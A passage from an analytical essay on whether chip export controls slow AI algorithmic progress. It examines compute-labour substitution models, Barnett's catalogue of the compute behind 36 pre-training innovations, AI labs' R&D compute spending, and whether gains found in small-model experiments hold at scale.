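E here is experimental compute rather than a number of experiments, and β is the same as 1 − φ. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that rate to be steady, the top and bottom must grow equally fast, so λ times the growth of E must equal β times the growth of A. Hence

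growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

In the long run, algorithms improve in proportion to how fast experimental compute grows, whatever its level.

After a one-time threefold cut in compute, the rate of discovery immediately falls by a factor of 3^λ. The laboratory then recovers its old growth rate, because it has used up fewer of the easy ideas than it would have without the cut. But A remains permanently lower than it would have been, by a factor of 3^(λ/β). The laboratory eventually reaches the same level of A, with a delay equal to the time its compute takes to grow threefold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A laboratory whose compute grew at that pace after the cut would end up about 11 months behind.

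Slower compute growth does more damage. Suppose the controls halve the exponential growth rate of a laboratory's compute, so that it grows 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. If its algorithms would have improved threefold a year, they now improve only 1.7-fold. After four years they are 9 times better than at the start instead of 81 times, which puts the laboratory two years behind. It falls another six months behind with each further year.

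A one-time rise in pressure, p, raises the level of A but not its long-run growth, just as a one-time rise in compute does. It can therefore make up for a one-time cut in compute, but to make up for slower growth in compute, pressure has to keep rising. In the example, by the fourth year the laboratory has about a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had. With σ at 1 and a weight of two thirds on compute, the break-even pressure has reached 4.9 by then. Researchers who became twice as productive in the first year and stayed that way would fall far short of this.

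A new export control suddenly cuts a laboratory's compute. If the rule's thresholds stay fixed while unrestricted chips improve, the laboratory's compute also grows more slowly than its rivals'. Relaxing a rule, as the United States did for the H200, partly reverses the cut.

Much of this depends on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that labour does not matter. They say they chose it because it is plausible and keeps the model simple. Their main evidence is that OpenAI's compute and the *time horizon* of AI systems, the length of task a system completes half the time, both grew exponentially. Staff numbers grew too, so we cannot tell from this which input was responsible. They also tested part of their model on two AI model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted. That supports the link between training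 compute and capability, but it does not test the link that matters here, between experiments and better algorithms.

When Whitfill and colleagues add labour to the model and let it keep growing, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because time horizons also depend directly on training compute, which researchers cannot replace in this model. Labour makes more difference to algorithmic progress alone. If compute has a weight of two thirds and would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year while staff grow 2.3-fold, halving the growth of compute slows algorithmic progress by about 37 percent. Under the same assumptions, a one-time threefold cut in compute delays algorithmic progress by about eight months, compared with eleven without labour.

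### How tight is the bottleneck?

The weight of two thirds comes from Epoch AI, which estimated that compute accounts for between 59 and 75 percent of OpenAI's research spending. If a company spends its money sensibly, an input's share of costs equals its *elasticity*, the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues use the same rule. For small cuts, σ therefore hardly matters, because losing 1 percent of compute reduces research effort by about two thirds of a percent whatever σ is. The rule is less reliable for a Chinese laboratory under export controls, because a company that cannot buy all the chips it wants may spend little on compute when another chip would be most valuable.

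For larger changes, σ matters again. Researchers debate its value mainly because of its bearing on a *software intelligence explosion*, a scenario in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute eventually limits progress, however many AI researchers are added. Epoch AI staff pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would stop an explosion early if it applied to AI research. Tom Davidson disagrees in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, which he expresses as a ρ between −0.2 and 0, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

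Several of his objections also apply to export controls. He argues that σ tends to be higher over longer periods, because people reorganise their work around whatever they have plenty of. A laboratory short of chips could do this over several years, for instance by training its staff to get more out of small experiments. He also argues that there are many ways to improve AI, some of which need little compute, so a laboratory can get round the shortage by concentrating on those. This is his best argument for the view that the controls backfire, but it holds only if the methods that need little compute can improve AI as much as those that need a lot.

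Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would go six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one. If differences in research skill are that large, a break-even pressure of 2 is not absurd. But the survey was about differences between people, and the backfire argument works only if the same people improve because their chips ran short.

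In another objection, Davidson notes that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This does not help a constrained laboratory catch up if its rivals have the same algorithms, because they can also run twice as many.

He also doubts that research depends on near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run per year fell over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a σ near 0 with experiments as the scarce input. It is not conclusive, because a few leading laboratories have acquired a growing share of the world's chips, so the number of such experiments may have fallen less where most of the important work was done.

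The dispute over σ matters much less for export controls than for an intelligence explosion. Davidson's scenario multiplies research labour thousands of times, so small differences in σ have enormous consequences. With compute fixed and equal weights, progress can become at most about 6 times faster if ρ is −0.4, and at most 32 times faster if ρ is −0.2. For a threefold cut in compute, however, the break-even pressure is 1.84 if ρ is −0.4, 1.79 if ρ is −0.2, and 1.73 if σ = 1, where progress has no ceiling. People who disagree completely about an intelligence explosion should therefore agree fairly closely about how moderate export controls affect research, at least if they give compute the same weight.

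### Controls and global progress

A laboratory could discover less in total and still contribute more to global AI progress if it publishes its findings. Archimedes (2025) suggested in *Archimedes's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, that export controls might be speeding up global progress in this way. In this account, Chinese laboratories short of compute concentrate on efficiency and publish what they find. American companies adopt it and spend their own effort on scaling, "effectively delegating research topics that China is motivated to handle."

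Another user, ryan_greenblatt, replied that compute for experiments is one of the main drivers of algorithmic progress, perhaps the main one, so the effect was unlikely to make up for the slower pace. Archimedes then conceded that the limits "undoubtedly slow China's progress" and that the loss probably outweighs the benefit of more varied research, but did not know how to put numbers on it.

Suppose, as an illustration, that Chinese laboratories would make 100 discoveries without the controls, 20 of them new to American laboratories. Cutting their compute threefold leaves 58 discoveries if σ and λ are both 1, the weights are equal and there is no pressure effect. If scarcity redirects their research so that 40 percent of those discoveries are new to the Americans, the world gains 23 instead of 20. In general, the world gains more under the controls only if the original share of Chinese work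 rises by a larger factor than the total falls. That is possible if Chinese laboratories would otherwise have repeated a lot of American research, but it is less likely the more original their work already was. The gain also depends on their continuing to publish.

A third user, cubefox, argued that labour probably matters more than compute. On this view, a Chinese company with half the chips of an American rival need not be at a disadvantage if it has twice as many researchers, whom it can hire at lower wages. In the formula with σ at 1 and equal weights, the two companies would have equal research effort. With two thirds of the weight on compute, the Chinese company's effort would be 21 percent lower than its rival's.

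Greenblatt answered that extra employees are a poor substitute for extra chips, because people do not work well in parallel. He agreed that labour matters somewhat more if it means making the same people faster, and guessed that AI companies would value doubling their compute as much as having their staff work 1.6 times as fast, or perhaps only 1.35 times. He also thought that well-enforced controls could plausibly cut Chinese companies' compute by a factor of 3. If the same trade-off holds for that larger change, their researchers would have to work between 1.6 and 2.1 times as fast to compensate. These figures are based on one commenter's guesses, but they fall in the same range as most of the break-even pressures for a threefold cut.

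### When chips do the research

So far labour has meant people, whom export controls do not take away, but AI models are now doing more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff once copied short snippets of code from chatbots, while the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 can write and edit entire files. Anthropic says its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI has published a chart, reproduced in Willison (2026), showing that its median researcher spent almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August. Willison's best guess is that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

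These agents run on chips, so compute now supplies research labour as well as experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, L can include AI researchers, whose number depends on the chips available to run them. If AI systems supplied all the labour, a threefold cut in compute would reduce both inputs to a third. F has constant returns to scale, so research effort would also fall to a third. The break-even pressure would then be 3 whatever the value of σ, because labour would fall as much as compute and could not make up for the loss.

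Laboratories are somewhere in between. Suppose people and AI systems are interchangeable, and AI does half the work. A threefold cut in compute then reduces labour by a third. With σ at 1 and equal weights, the break-even pressure rises from 1.7 to 2.1. At σ = 2.58 it rises from 1.6 to 2.0, so the more optimistic estimate of substitution also becomes much less reassuring.

Nobody outside the laboratories knows how far this has gone. Cunningham and colleagues treat people, experimental compute and *inference compute*, which runs the AI researchers, as separate inputs. They found no public data on how much laboratories spend on inference compute for research. Measures of what AI adds to research vary widely. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The document published with Anthropic's Claude Mythos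 Preview model gives a self-reported figure of about 4. Merged code per engineer at Anthropic rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but discoveries may not have risen as much.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly calculate whether the process could already sustain itself. For that to happen, each one-point rise in AI capability on Epoch AI's index would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent and believe it is rising. Below the threshold, a laboratory that loses chips falls behind roughly as the simple model describes, but above it a small early disadvantage could compound, and the eventual effect of export controls would be far larger than the initial one. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the team say that they do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and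 cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In Tadepalli's (2026) model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better AI can help research by doing more kinds of task (capability) or more work per chip (efficiency). A more capable model spreads the same chips over more tasks but doesn't add researchers. If a Chinese laboratory had a model as good as OpenAI's and a third of the chips, it would have a third as many AI researchers. With σ set at 0.61, efficiency limits progress more than capability does in 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. This suggests that a shortage of chips would hurt where research is already most constrained. It also makes methods for running models with less compute more valuable, since they enlarge the AI workforce, although a laboratory with more chips gains more extra researchers from the same method. Tadepalli leaves out the compute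 that experiments need, so his model captures only part of what a laboratory would lose.

For now, people can do much of the agents' work at a cost that is not obviously higher. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement had taken about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 of compute each to improve on the record of March 2026, and they made only small contributions. Losing its agents would therefore have set a laboratory back little on this task. But the contest predates GPT-6 Astra, and once agents do research that people cannot match at a similar price, a laboratory short of chips will no longer be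 able to give the work back to its staff.

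## How much compute past algorithmic discoveries used

A production function treats research compute as one quantity, so it can't be used to work out whether a typical discovery takes one chip or a thousand. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated the compute used by the experiments in each of the papers behind two leading models. He covers only published experiments, which is a major limitation, but his catalogue is the most direct evidence on whether a laboratory short of chips can still make discoveries.

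### The catalogue

Barnett chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the best open models when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail. He traced them back through two earlier Llama models and DeepSeek-V2, and listed 36 innovations in *pre-training*, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. He counted a method if one of these models used it or used something it inspired.

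For each innovation, he read the original paper, estimated the number of operations (FLOP) needed to train every model in it, including those that only tested variants, and added them up. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The team that invented the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Together, those chips were less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

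| Innovation | What it does | FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides what a training run keeps in memory among many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| PTD-P (2021) | Combines several ways of splitting a model across chips | Negligible | 479 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balances model size against amount of data | 1.1 × 10²³ | Not known |
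| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes a Transformer's main step with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Reduces the memory a model needs while running | 1.6 × 10²³ | Not known |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | Not known |

Nine of the 36 discoveries needed a negligible number of operations. Eight of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers know in advance that the model will come out the same and need only a few training steps to see whether the method is faster. Several of them still needed a lot of hardware because they spread work over many chips. ZeRO needed the equivalent of 50 H100s, and PTD-P needed nearly 500.

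Among the other 27, the FLOP used grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). The amount of computing a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Universities produced seven of the 36 discoveries, including FlashAttention. Five of these used less than three H100s' worth of hardware, which is good evidence that people with few chips can make important ones. The other two, from 2023 and 2024, used much more compute. One used the equivalent of 400 H100s and the other used more than 10²³ FLOP.

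### The cap test

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. He tested one cap equal to the total operations OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, and another that limited hardware to eight H100s. Each would have excluded only about half of the 36 innovations. From this test, he concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and he infers that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

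Thirteen of the innovations have no hardware figure for the hardware test, including every one from 2024 and most of those that used the most operations. For these, we can roughly estimate how long eight H100s would have taken. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that most training runs at 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed. At 25 percent, eight H100s could have done the work for three of the thirteen within about two months each. A fourth, a tool for splitting text into tokens, needed almost no computing. The other nine would have taken between one and six years each, which is too long to be practical.

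Under the cap of eight H100s, 18 of the 36 innovations would have been possible, so "about half" is accurate, but that average hides a change over time. The cap would have allowed 14 of the 22 innovations from before 2023 but only four of the 14 from 2023 and 2024. Eight H100s would have been generous in 2017, since they are nearly a hundred times as fast as the machine used for the Transformer, but they were a severe restriction by 2024.

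Export controls are much looser than a cap of eight H100s. RAND puts DeepSeek's purchase before the controls at 10,000 A100s, equivalent to about 3,100 H100s at Barnett's conversion rate. Barnett projects that the median innovation of 2028 will use fewer than that, at 1,000 H100s. Excluding innovations with negligible FLOP, he projects a median of about 10²⁴ operations, which would take 1,000 H100s about seven weeks. He thinks caps at this level might slow progress by then. The hardware projection is uncertain, since four years of growth at the low and high ends of his confidence interval would give 200 and 2,800 H100s.

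In a later paper, *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as compute. He still favours stricter enforcement of export controls, but mainly so that governments can track where the chips are.

### One experiment and a thousand

The cap test shows whether a laboratory could have run the experiments behind each innovation on its own, but not how many innovations the laboratory could have found in a year. Export controls could reduce that number without making any single experiment impossible.

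Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100s, with roughly half of that year's compute going to research and training. If that half went entirely to experiments using 1,000 H100s each, OpenAI could run more than 800 at once. A laboratory with only DeepSeek's 10,000 A100s could run three. Both would pass Barnett's test for 2028, but the smaller laboratory would make discoveries more slowly unless it were far better at choosing experiments.

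It is therefore fairly safe to infer that a Chinese laboratory under export controls can still discover methods of the kind in the catalogue. The inference that it can discover them as fast as before is much less secure, because it requires an estimate of how many experiments a laboratory runs for each success, and Barnett had no data on that.

His inference also concerns progress in rival states, which can include methods their laboratories learn from abroad. Only six of the 36 innovations came from China, and that share probably overstates China's contribution, because developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations he lists for V3. A Chinese laboratory could adopt the other 30 from published papers whether or not it had the chips to discover them.

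Four of DeepSeek's five discoveries used more than 8 × 10²² FLOP each, which puts them in the top third of the catalogue by compute.

### What the count leaves out

The most important omission is the compute used in failed experiments. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much compute they left unreported. Some failures are avoidable, but others are not, because researchers run experiments when they can't predict the results. The true compute requirement is therefore almost certainly higher than the reported amount.

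Testing a method at larger scale takes still more compute, and only some of the papers did so. In one example from the catalogue, OpenAI's original paper on fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, reported using 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to validate the method. A developer that adopts a published method may therefore still need substantial compute to check it. This example does not show how often gains found in small models persist in large ones.

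Barnett also leaves out the compute used by the earlier research that each paper builds on. Including it would raise the total, but a laboratory that can read the earlier papers does not have to use that compute again.

Other omissions could change the answer in either direction. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret, and those methods may have needed larger experiments than the ones in open models, or may be similar to them. *Post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason, is also missing. When Barnett wrote, it generally used much less compute than pre-training, so finding better methods for it may also have taken less compute. He warns that this may not last as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

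The count also gives every innovation the same weight, so the Transformer counts as much as the tool for splitting text. Suppose each of the 18 innovations under the eight-H100 cap reduced the compute needed for a given capability by 10 percent, and each of the 18 above it reduced it by 30 percent. The cap would then exclude half of the innovations but more than three-quarters of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. With the percentages reversed, it would exclude less than a quarter. The Transformer took very little compute to develop, which shows that small experiments can produce enormous gains, but nobody has matched the compute used to develop each innovation in the catalogue to its compute-equivalent gain. Barnett lists this as future work, and it would improve the cap test more than a longer catalogue would.

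### What researchers could do with less

These figures all come from a time when the leading laboratories had plenty of compute, and people with plenty of compute use it freely. In Barnett's data, papers that used more hardware also used more FLOP, and he thinks the growth in hardware at least partly caused the growth in FLOP. To that extent, his trend reflects how much compute researchers had and overstates how much the discoveries required.

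Barnett expects researchers to run smaller experiments under a tight limit, which could save a lot of compute. A training run's compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of data, so halving both cuts it to a quarter. Nine innovations would each have taken more than a year on eight H100s. To finish each in two months, researchers would have had to use between 6 and 40 times less compute, which means shrinking both the model and the dataset to between two-fifths and a sixth of their original size. That is a large reduction but not an unreasonable one, provided the smaller experiments still lead to the right conclusions.

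Saving compute this way helps less with methods such as ZeRO and PTD-P, where the difficulty is having enough chips at one time. Running 50 chips for ten times as long does not show how a method performs on 500. However, a laboratory with only 50 chips has little use for a way of coordinating 500, so it may not lose much by failing to discover one.

Adaptation could therefore reduce the compute needed for a single successful experiment by a factor of ten or more. Stopping bad experiments early would also reduce the compute wasted on failures. Whether these savings would be enough depends on how many unpublished experiments laboratories run, and the only evidence on that comes from their total spending.

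### What whole laboratories spend

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute in 2024 relies on reports in The Information and the New York Times, which drew on documents shown to investors that September. The reported figures were $3 billion for "training" compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for "research" compute, whose cost OpenAI spread over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which implies $2 billion of research compute used in 2024. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training, Epoch AI combined the two, for a total of $5 billion. It estimated the final training runs of the released models separately, using evidence such as the size of the cluster that trained GPT-4.5, and got a total of about $500 million.

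This explains the earlier report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training. The ratio evidently compares the $1 billion with the $3 billion. Final runs cost only about $500 million, so at least $2.5 billion of the "training" spending must have gone on something else, such as trial runs and models that OpenAI never released. OpenAI used about nine times as much research and development compute outside final runs as it did on them. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute by multiplying the compute of released models by a third, so they probably started from far too low a figure for OpenAI.

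OpenAI is not unusual in this. When the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they had to publish what they spent on research and development compute. Denain and Wu compared those figures with the estimated cost of the models each company had released:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
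| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on the cost of training one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's budget leaves out the hardware it owns. The shares also measure spending, and because chips sit idle more often during experiments, experiments probably made up a smaller share of the computing than of the spending. But even with a generous margin for error, final runs took a minority of the spending at all three companies.

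Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused it of large-scale distillation (training on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models), which is one way to reduce the need for experiments. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. Still, MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies with small budgets, spent most of their compute on something other than final runs, even though they could read everything in Barnett's catalogue.

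### The gap between published and total cost

The experiments behind all 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Denain and Wu convert operations to dollars by this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimate uses an H800 with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 25 percent utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the chip achieves) and a price of $2 per chip-hour. Repeating every experiment in the catalogue would then cost about $3.3 million, or $2 million to $8 million across the range of assumptions. The Transformer's experiments would cost about $90. The whole catalogue would take about 1.7 million chip-hours, well below the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final run alone.

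OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion in 2024 on research and development compute outside its final training runs. An unknown share of that went to the search for better algorithms. If the share was only a tenth, OpenAI spent over a hundred times more on the search that year than it would cost to repeat a decade of published experiments from around the world.

A factor of a hundred is only a guess, but it illustrates which discoveries unpublished experiments would matter for. DeepSeek's published experiments on multi-head latent attention would cost about $350,000. If every such success requires a hundred times its published compute, the total is $35 million, and MiniMax could afford four a year if it did nothing else. After a threefold cut in its compute, it could afford one. The Transformer's cost would rise only to $9,000, which hardly any laboratory would notice. Export controls could therefore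 do little harm to the search for methods that are cheap to discover, but a great deal to the search for expensive ones, which appear to have become more common in the catalogue.

The compute used in final training runs can fall while spending on development grows. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. But OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was expected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

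### What the spending says about the value of experiments

A company that spends sensibly keeps running experiments until the last one is worth about what it costs. Heavy spending is therefore evidence that experiments are still worth a lot to these companies after they have run many.

Anthropic's accounts suggest the same thing more strongly, because it could have sold the compute instead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, so each dollar spent on serving brought in nearly seven. Demand exceeded the compute it had, yet the outlet estimates that at least $5.9 billion of its compute went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The customers it turned away might have paid less than the average, and the filing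 does not separate research from training. But Anthropic still gave up sales to keep chips for development, so it evidently thinks that more development compute is worth having. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2026) attributes this to the laboratories expecting their current models to look poor within a year and selling them mainly to finance the next ones.

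We cannot tell from any of this how many discoveries a laboratory would lose if it lost chips. Suppose a laboratory plans 100 experiments at $1 million each, of which 50 are worth $20 million apiece and the other 50 are worth $1.1 million apiece. Each is worth more than it costs, so it makes sense to run them all. If the laboratory loses half its chips and can tell which experiments are promising, it drops the weaker 50 and loses about 5 percent of the total value. If it cannot tell, it loses about half. The original budget is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how well researchers can judge an experiment before running it. According to the backfire argument, scarcity would improve that skill.

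An experiment can also be worth more to a company than to the field. Finding a method a month before a rival may be worth billions, even if the rival would have found and published it anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic may be paying large sums to rediscover each other's secrets. A country that cannot run such experiments is delayed, but it may still get the method.

Chinese laboratories cannot buy all the chips they want, so their spending may instead understate the value of experiments. MiniMax's $141 million reflects what the company could get and afford, and does not measure how much more it would have discovered with three times the chips.

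## Whether gains found in small experiments hold in large models

The number of discoveries a laboratory loses when it has fewer chips depends on how much its researchers can learn from the experiments they can still run. If methods that help small models reliably help large ones, the laboratory can test its ideas on small models and use the best in its final training run. If they don't, it may have as many ideas as before but not know which ones would work in a large model.

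Small experiments can mislead in both directions. A laboratory may drop a method that looks useless in a small model but would be valuable in a large one. Another method may look good in a small model but do little in a large one.

### Finding a gain and realising it

A method may be useful only in large models even though researchers can discover it with small ones. Arguments about export controls often confuse the scale needed to discover a method with the scale needed to benefit from it.

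Suppose a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.7 in a test with 10¹⁸ operations, which means it does worse than the old method, but the gain grows 1.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. With 10²³ operations the gain would be nearly 4, though only a laboratory with a lot of compute could realise it. A laboratory that ran only the 10¹⁸ test would reject the method. If it ran tests with 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations, it would see gains of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.98 and might well guess that the gain would keep growing. The two smaller tests together use only 11 percent as much compute as the largest.

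This works only if the trend is steady and the measurements are precise enough to reveal it, and both are often in doubt.

### Tests at two small sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues divide methods into two classes in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). *Compute-independent* methods give similar gains at every scale, while *compute-dependent* methods help little or even hurt performance at small scale but help a lot at large scale. The division concerns the scale at which a method's main benefits appear. Sanderson and colleagues say that researchers may still first identify a compute-dependent method in small experiments.

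The experiments tested several methods on nanoGPT, a simple public program for training language models, using models with about 50 million and about 110 million *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. Each method's gain was based on how many steps a model using it needed to match the unmodified baseline's final *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that needed half as many steps as the baseline had a gain of 2.

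| Method | What it does | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps signals inside the model at a steady size | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Tell the model how far apart tokens are | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory by sharing stored data | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

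The combined gain of about 3.5 is decent evidence that a laboratory with very little compute can measure useful improvements. But the gain fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these methods help equally at every scale. Two model sizes are too few to tell whether the gain would keep falling as models grow.

The evidence for the compute-dependent class is weaker. Its two methods were harmful in the small model and roughly neutral in the larger one, but neither became useful. The reported losses also contradict the reported gains. In the larger model, both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, so by the study's definition their gains should be at least 1.

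Multi-query attention is also an odd example of a method whose value only scale can reveal, because its purpose is to save memory when a model runs, and researchers can calculate that saving on paper. It divides the memory used to store data about earlier tokens by the number of attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens.

Josephson (2025), one of the team, drew a stronger conclusion than the experiments support, writing in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute "to develop and validate" and that export controls will therefore slow their discovery. The paper's estimates suggest that the largest gains came from compute-dependent methods, with 20 to 50 for the Transformer against about 1.7 each for layer normalisation and rotary embeddings. But the estimates don't measure how much compute it took to find those methods.

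### A decade of progress, rebuilt from small models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team at MIT, tried to explain this figure with experiments. The numbers here are from the latest version of the MIT paper and differ from those in the first.

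Researchers took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older one. Most of the modern components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and together they improved it by less than a factor of 10.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the switch to the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain over the older design, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold. For the changes made since the first Transformers, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain 1.33-fold. The team suspects that modern components work well together, so removing one does more harm than its own contribution would explain. A laboratory that tests its ideas one at a time will therefore overestimate their combined gain, and it needs further runs to measure it.

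The team then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. It trained both at a range of sizes and fitted the loss L to compute C:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α, which measures how fast the rest falls, was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows roughly as C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute and 0.39 is 0.093/0.067 − 1. Each tenfold increase in C makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 at an easy target to 29 at a harder one.

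If this trend continues up to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, total progress is a factor of 3,360. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and correcting the balance between model size and data accounts for a factor of 3.7. Together, these two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, where two tenfold gains count as much as one hundredfold gain. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6.

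Most of this is extrapolation. The largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the 2023 estimate extends the fitted lines to more than 60,000 times as much compute. When the team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total estimated gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for more than half of it, so it is fairly safe to say that they mattered most, but the size of their contribution is uncertain.

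The first version extrapolated to a larger budget, 2 × 10²³ operations. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, gave the share as 91 percent in its announcement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes a total of 21,400 from that version. The change in the total from 21,400 to 3,360 is a good reason not to rely on either number.

If the general picture is right, small developers have gained much less from a decade of research than large ones. At 10¹⁶ operations, total progress may have been only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved over ten years. A laboratory that loses chips would therefore also benefit less from the methods it already has.

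*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also argues that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover. That is plausible, but the histories of its two main examples support it less than one might expect.

### The Transformer was easy to notice

"Attention Is All You Need," which introduced the Transformer, describes models trained on a single machine with eight chips. The smaller model took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train and beat the best earlier system for translating English into German, a group of models that had together taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations and translated English into French about as well as a group of older models that had taken 1.2 × 10²¹.

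Sanderson and colleagues base their estimate of a 20- to 50-fold advantage on these original experiments. The MIT tests found an advantage of about 8-fold at roughly 10¹⁵ operations, less than a thousandth of the compute used for the smaller 2017 model. Any competent researcher would have noticed that the Transformer was better even at this small scale, although its advantage reached a factor of several hundred only at enormous scale.

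Small experiments were less reliable in other fields. Sanderson and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scale. A speech laboratory with few chips could reasonably have tried a Transformer and gone back to LSTMs.

A history of successful discoveries also omits methods that would have worked in large models but looked bad in every experiment researchers had the compute to run. If such methods are common, that history will make small experiments look more reliable than they are.

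### A scaling law that small experiments got wrong

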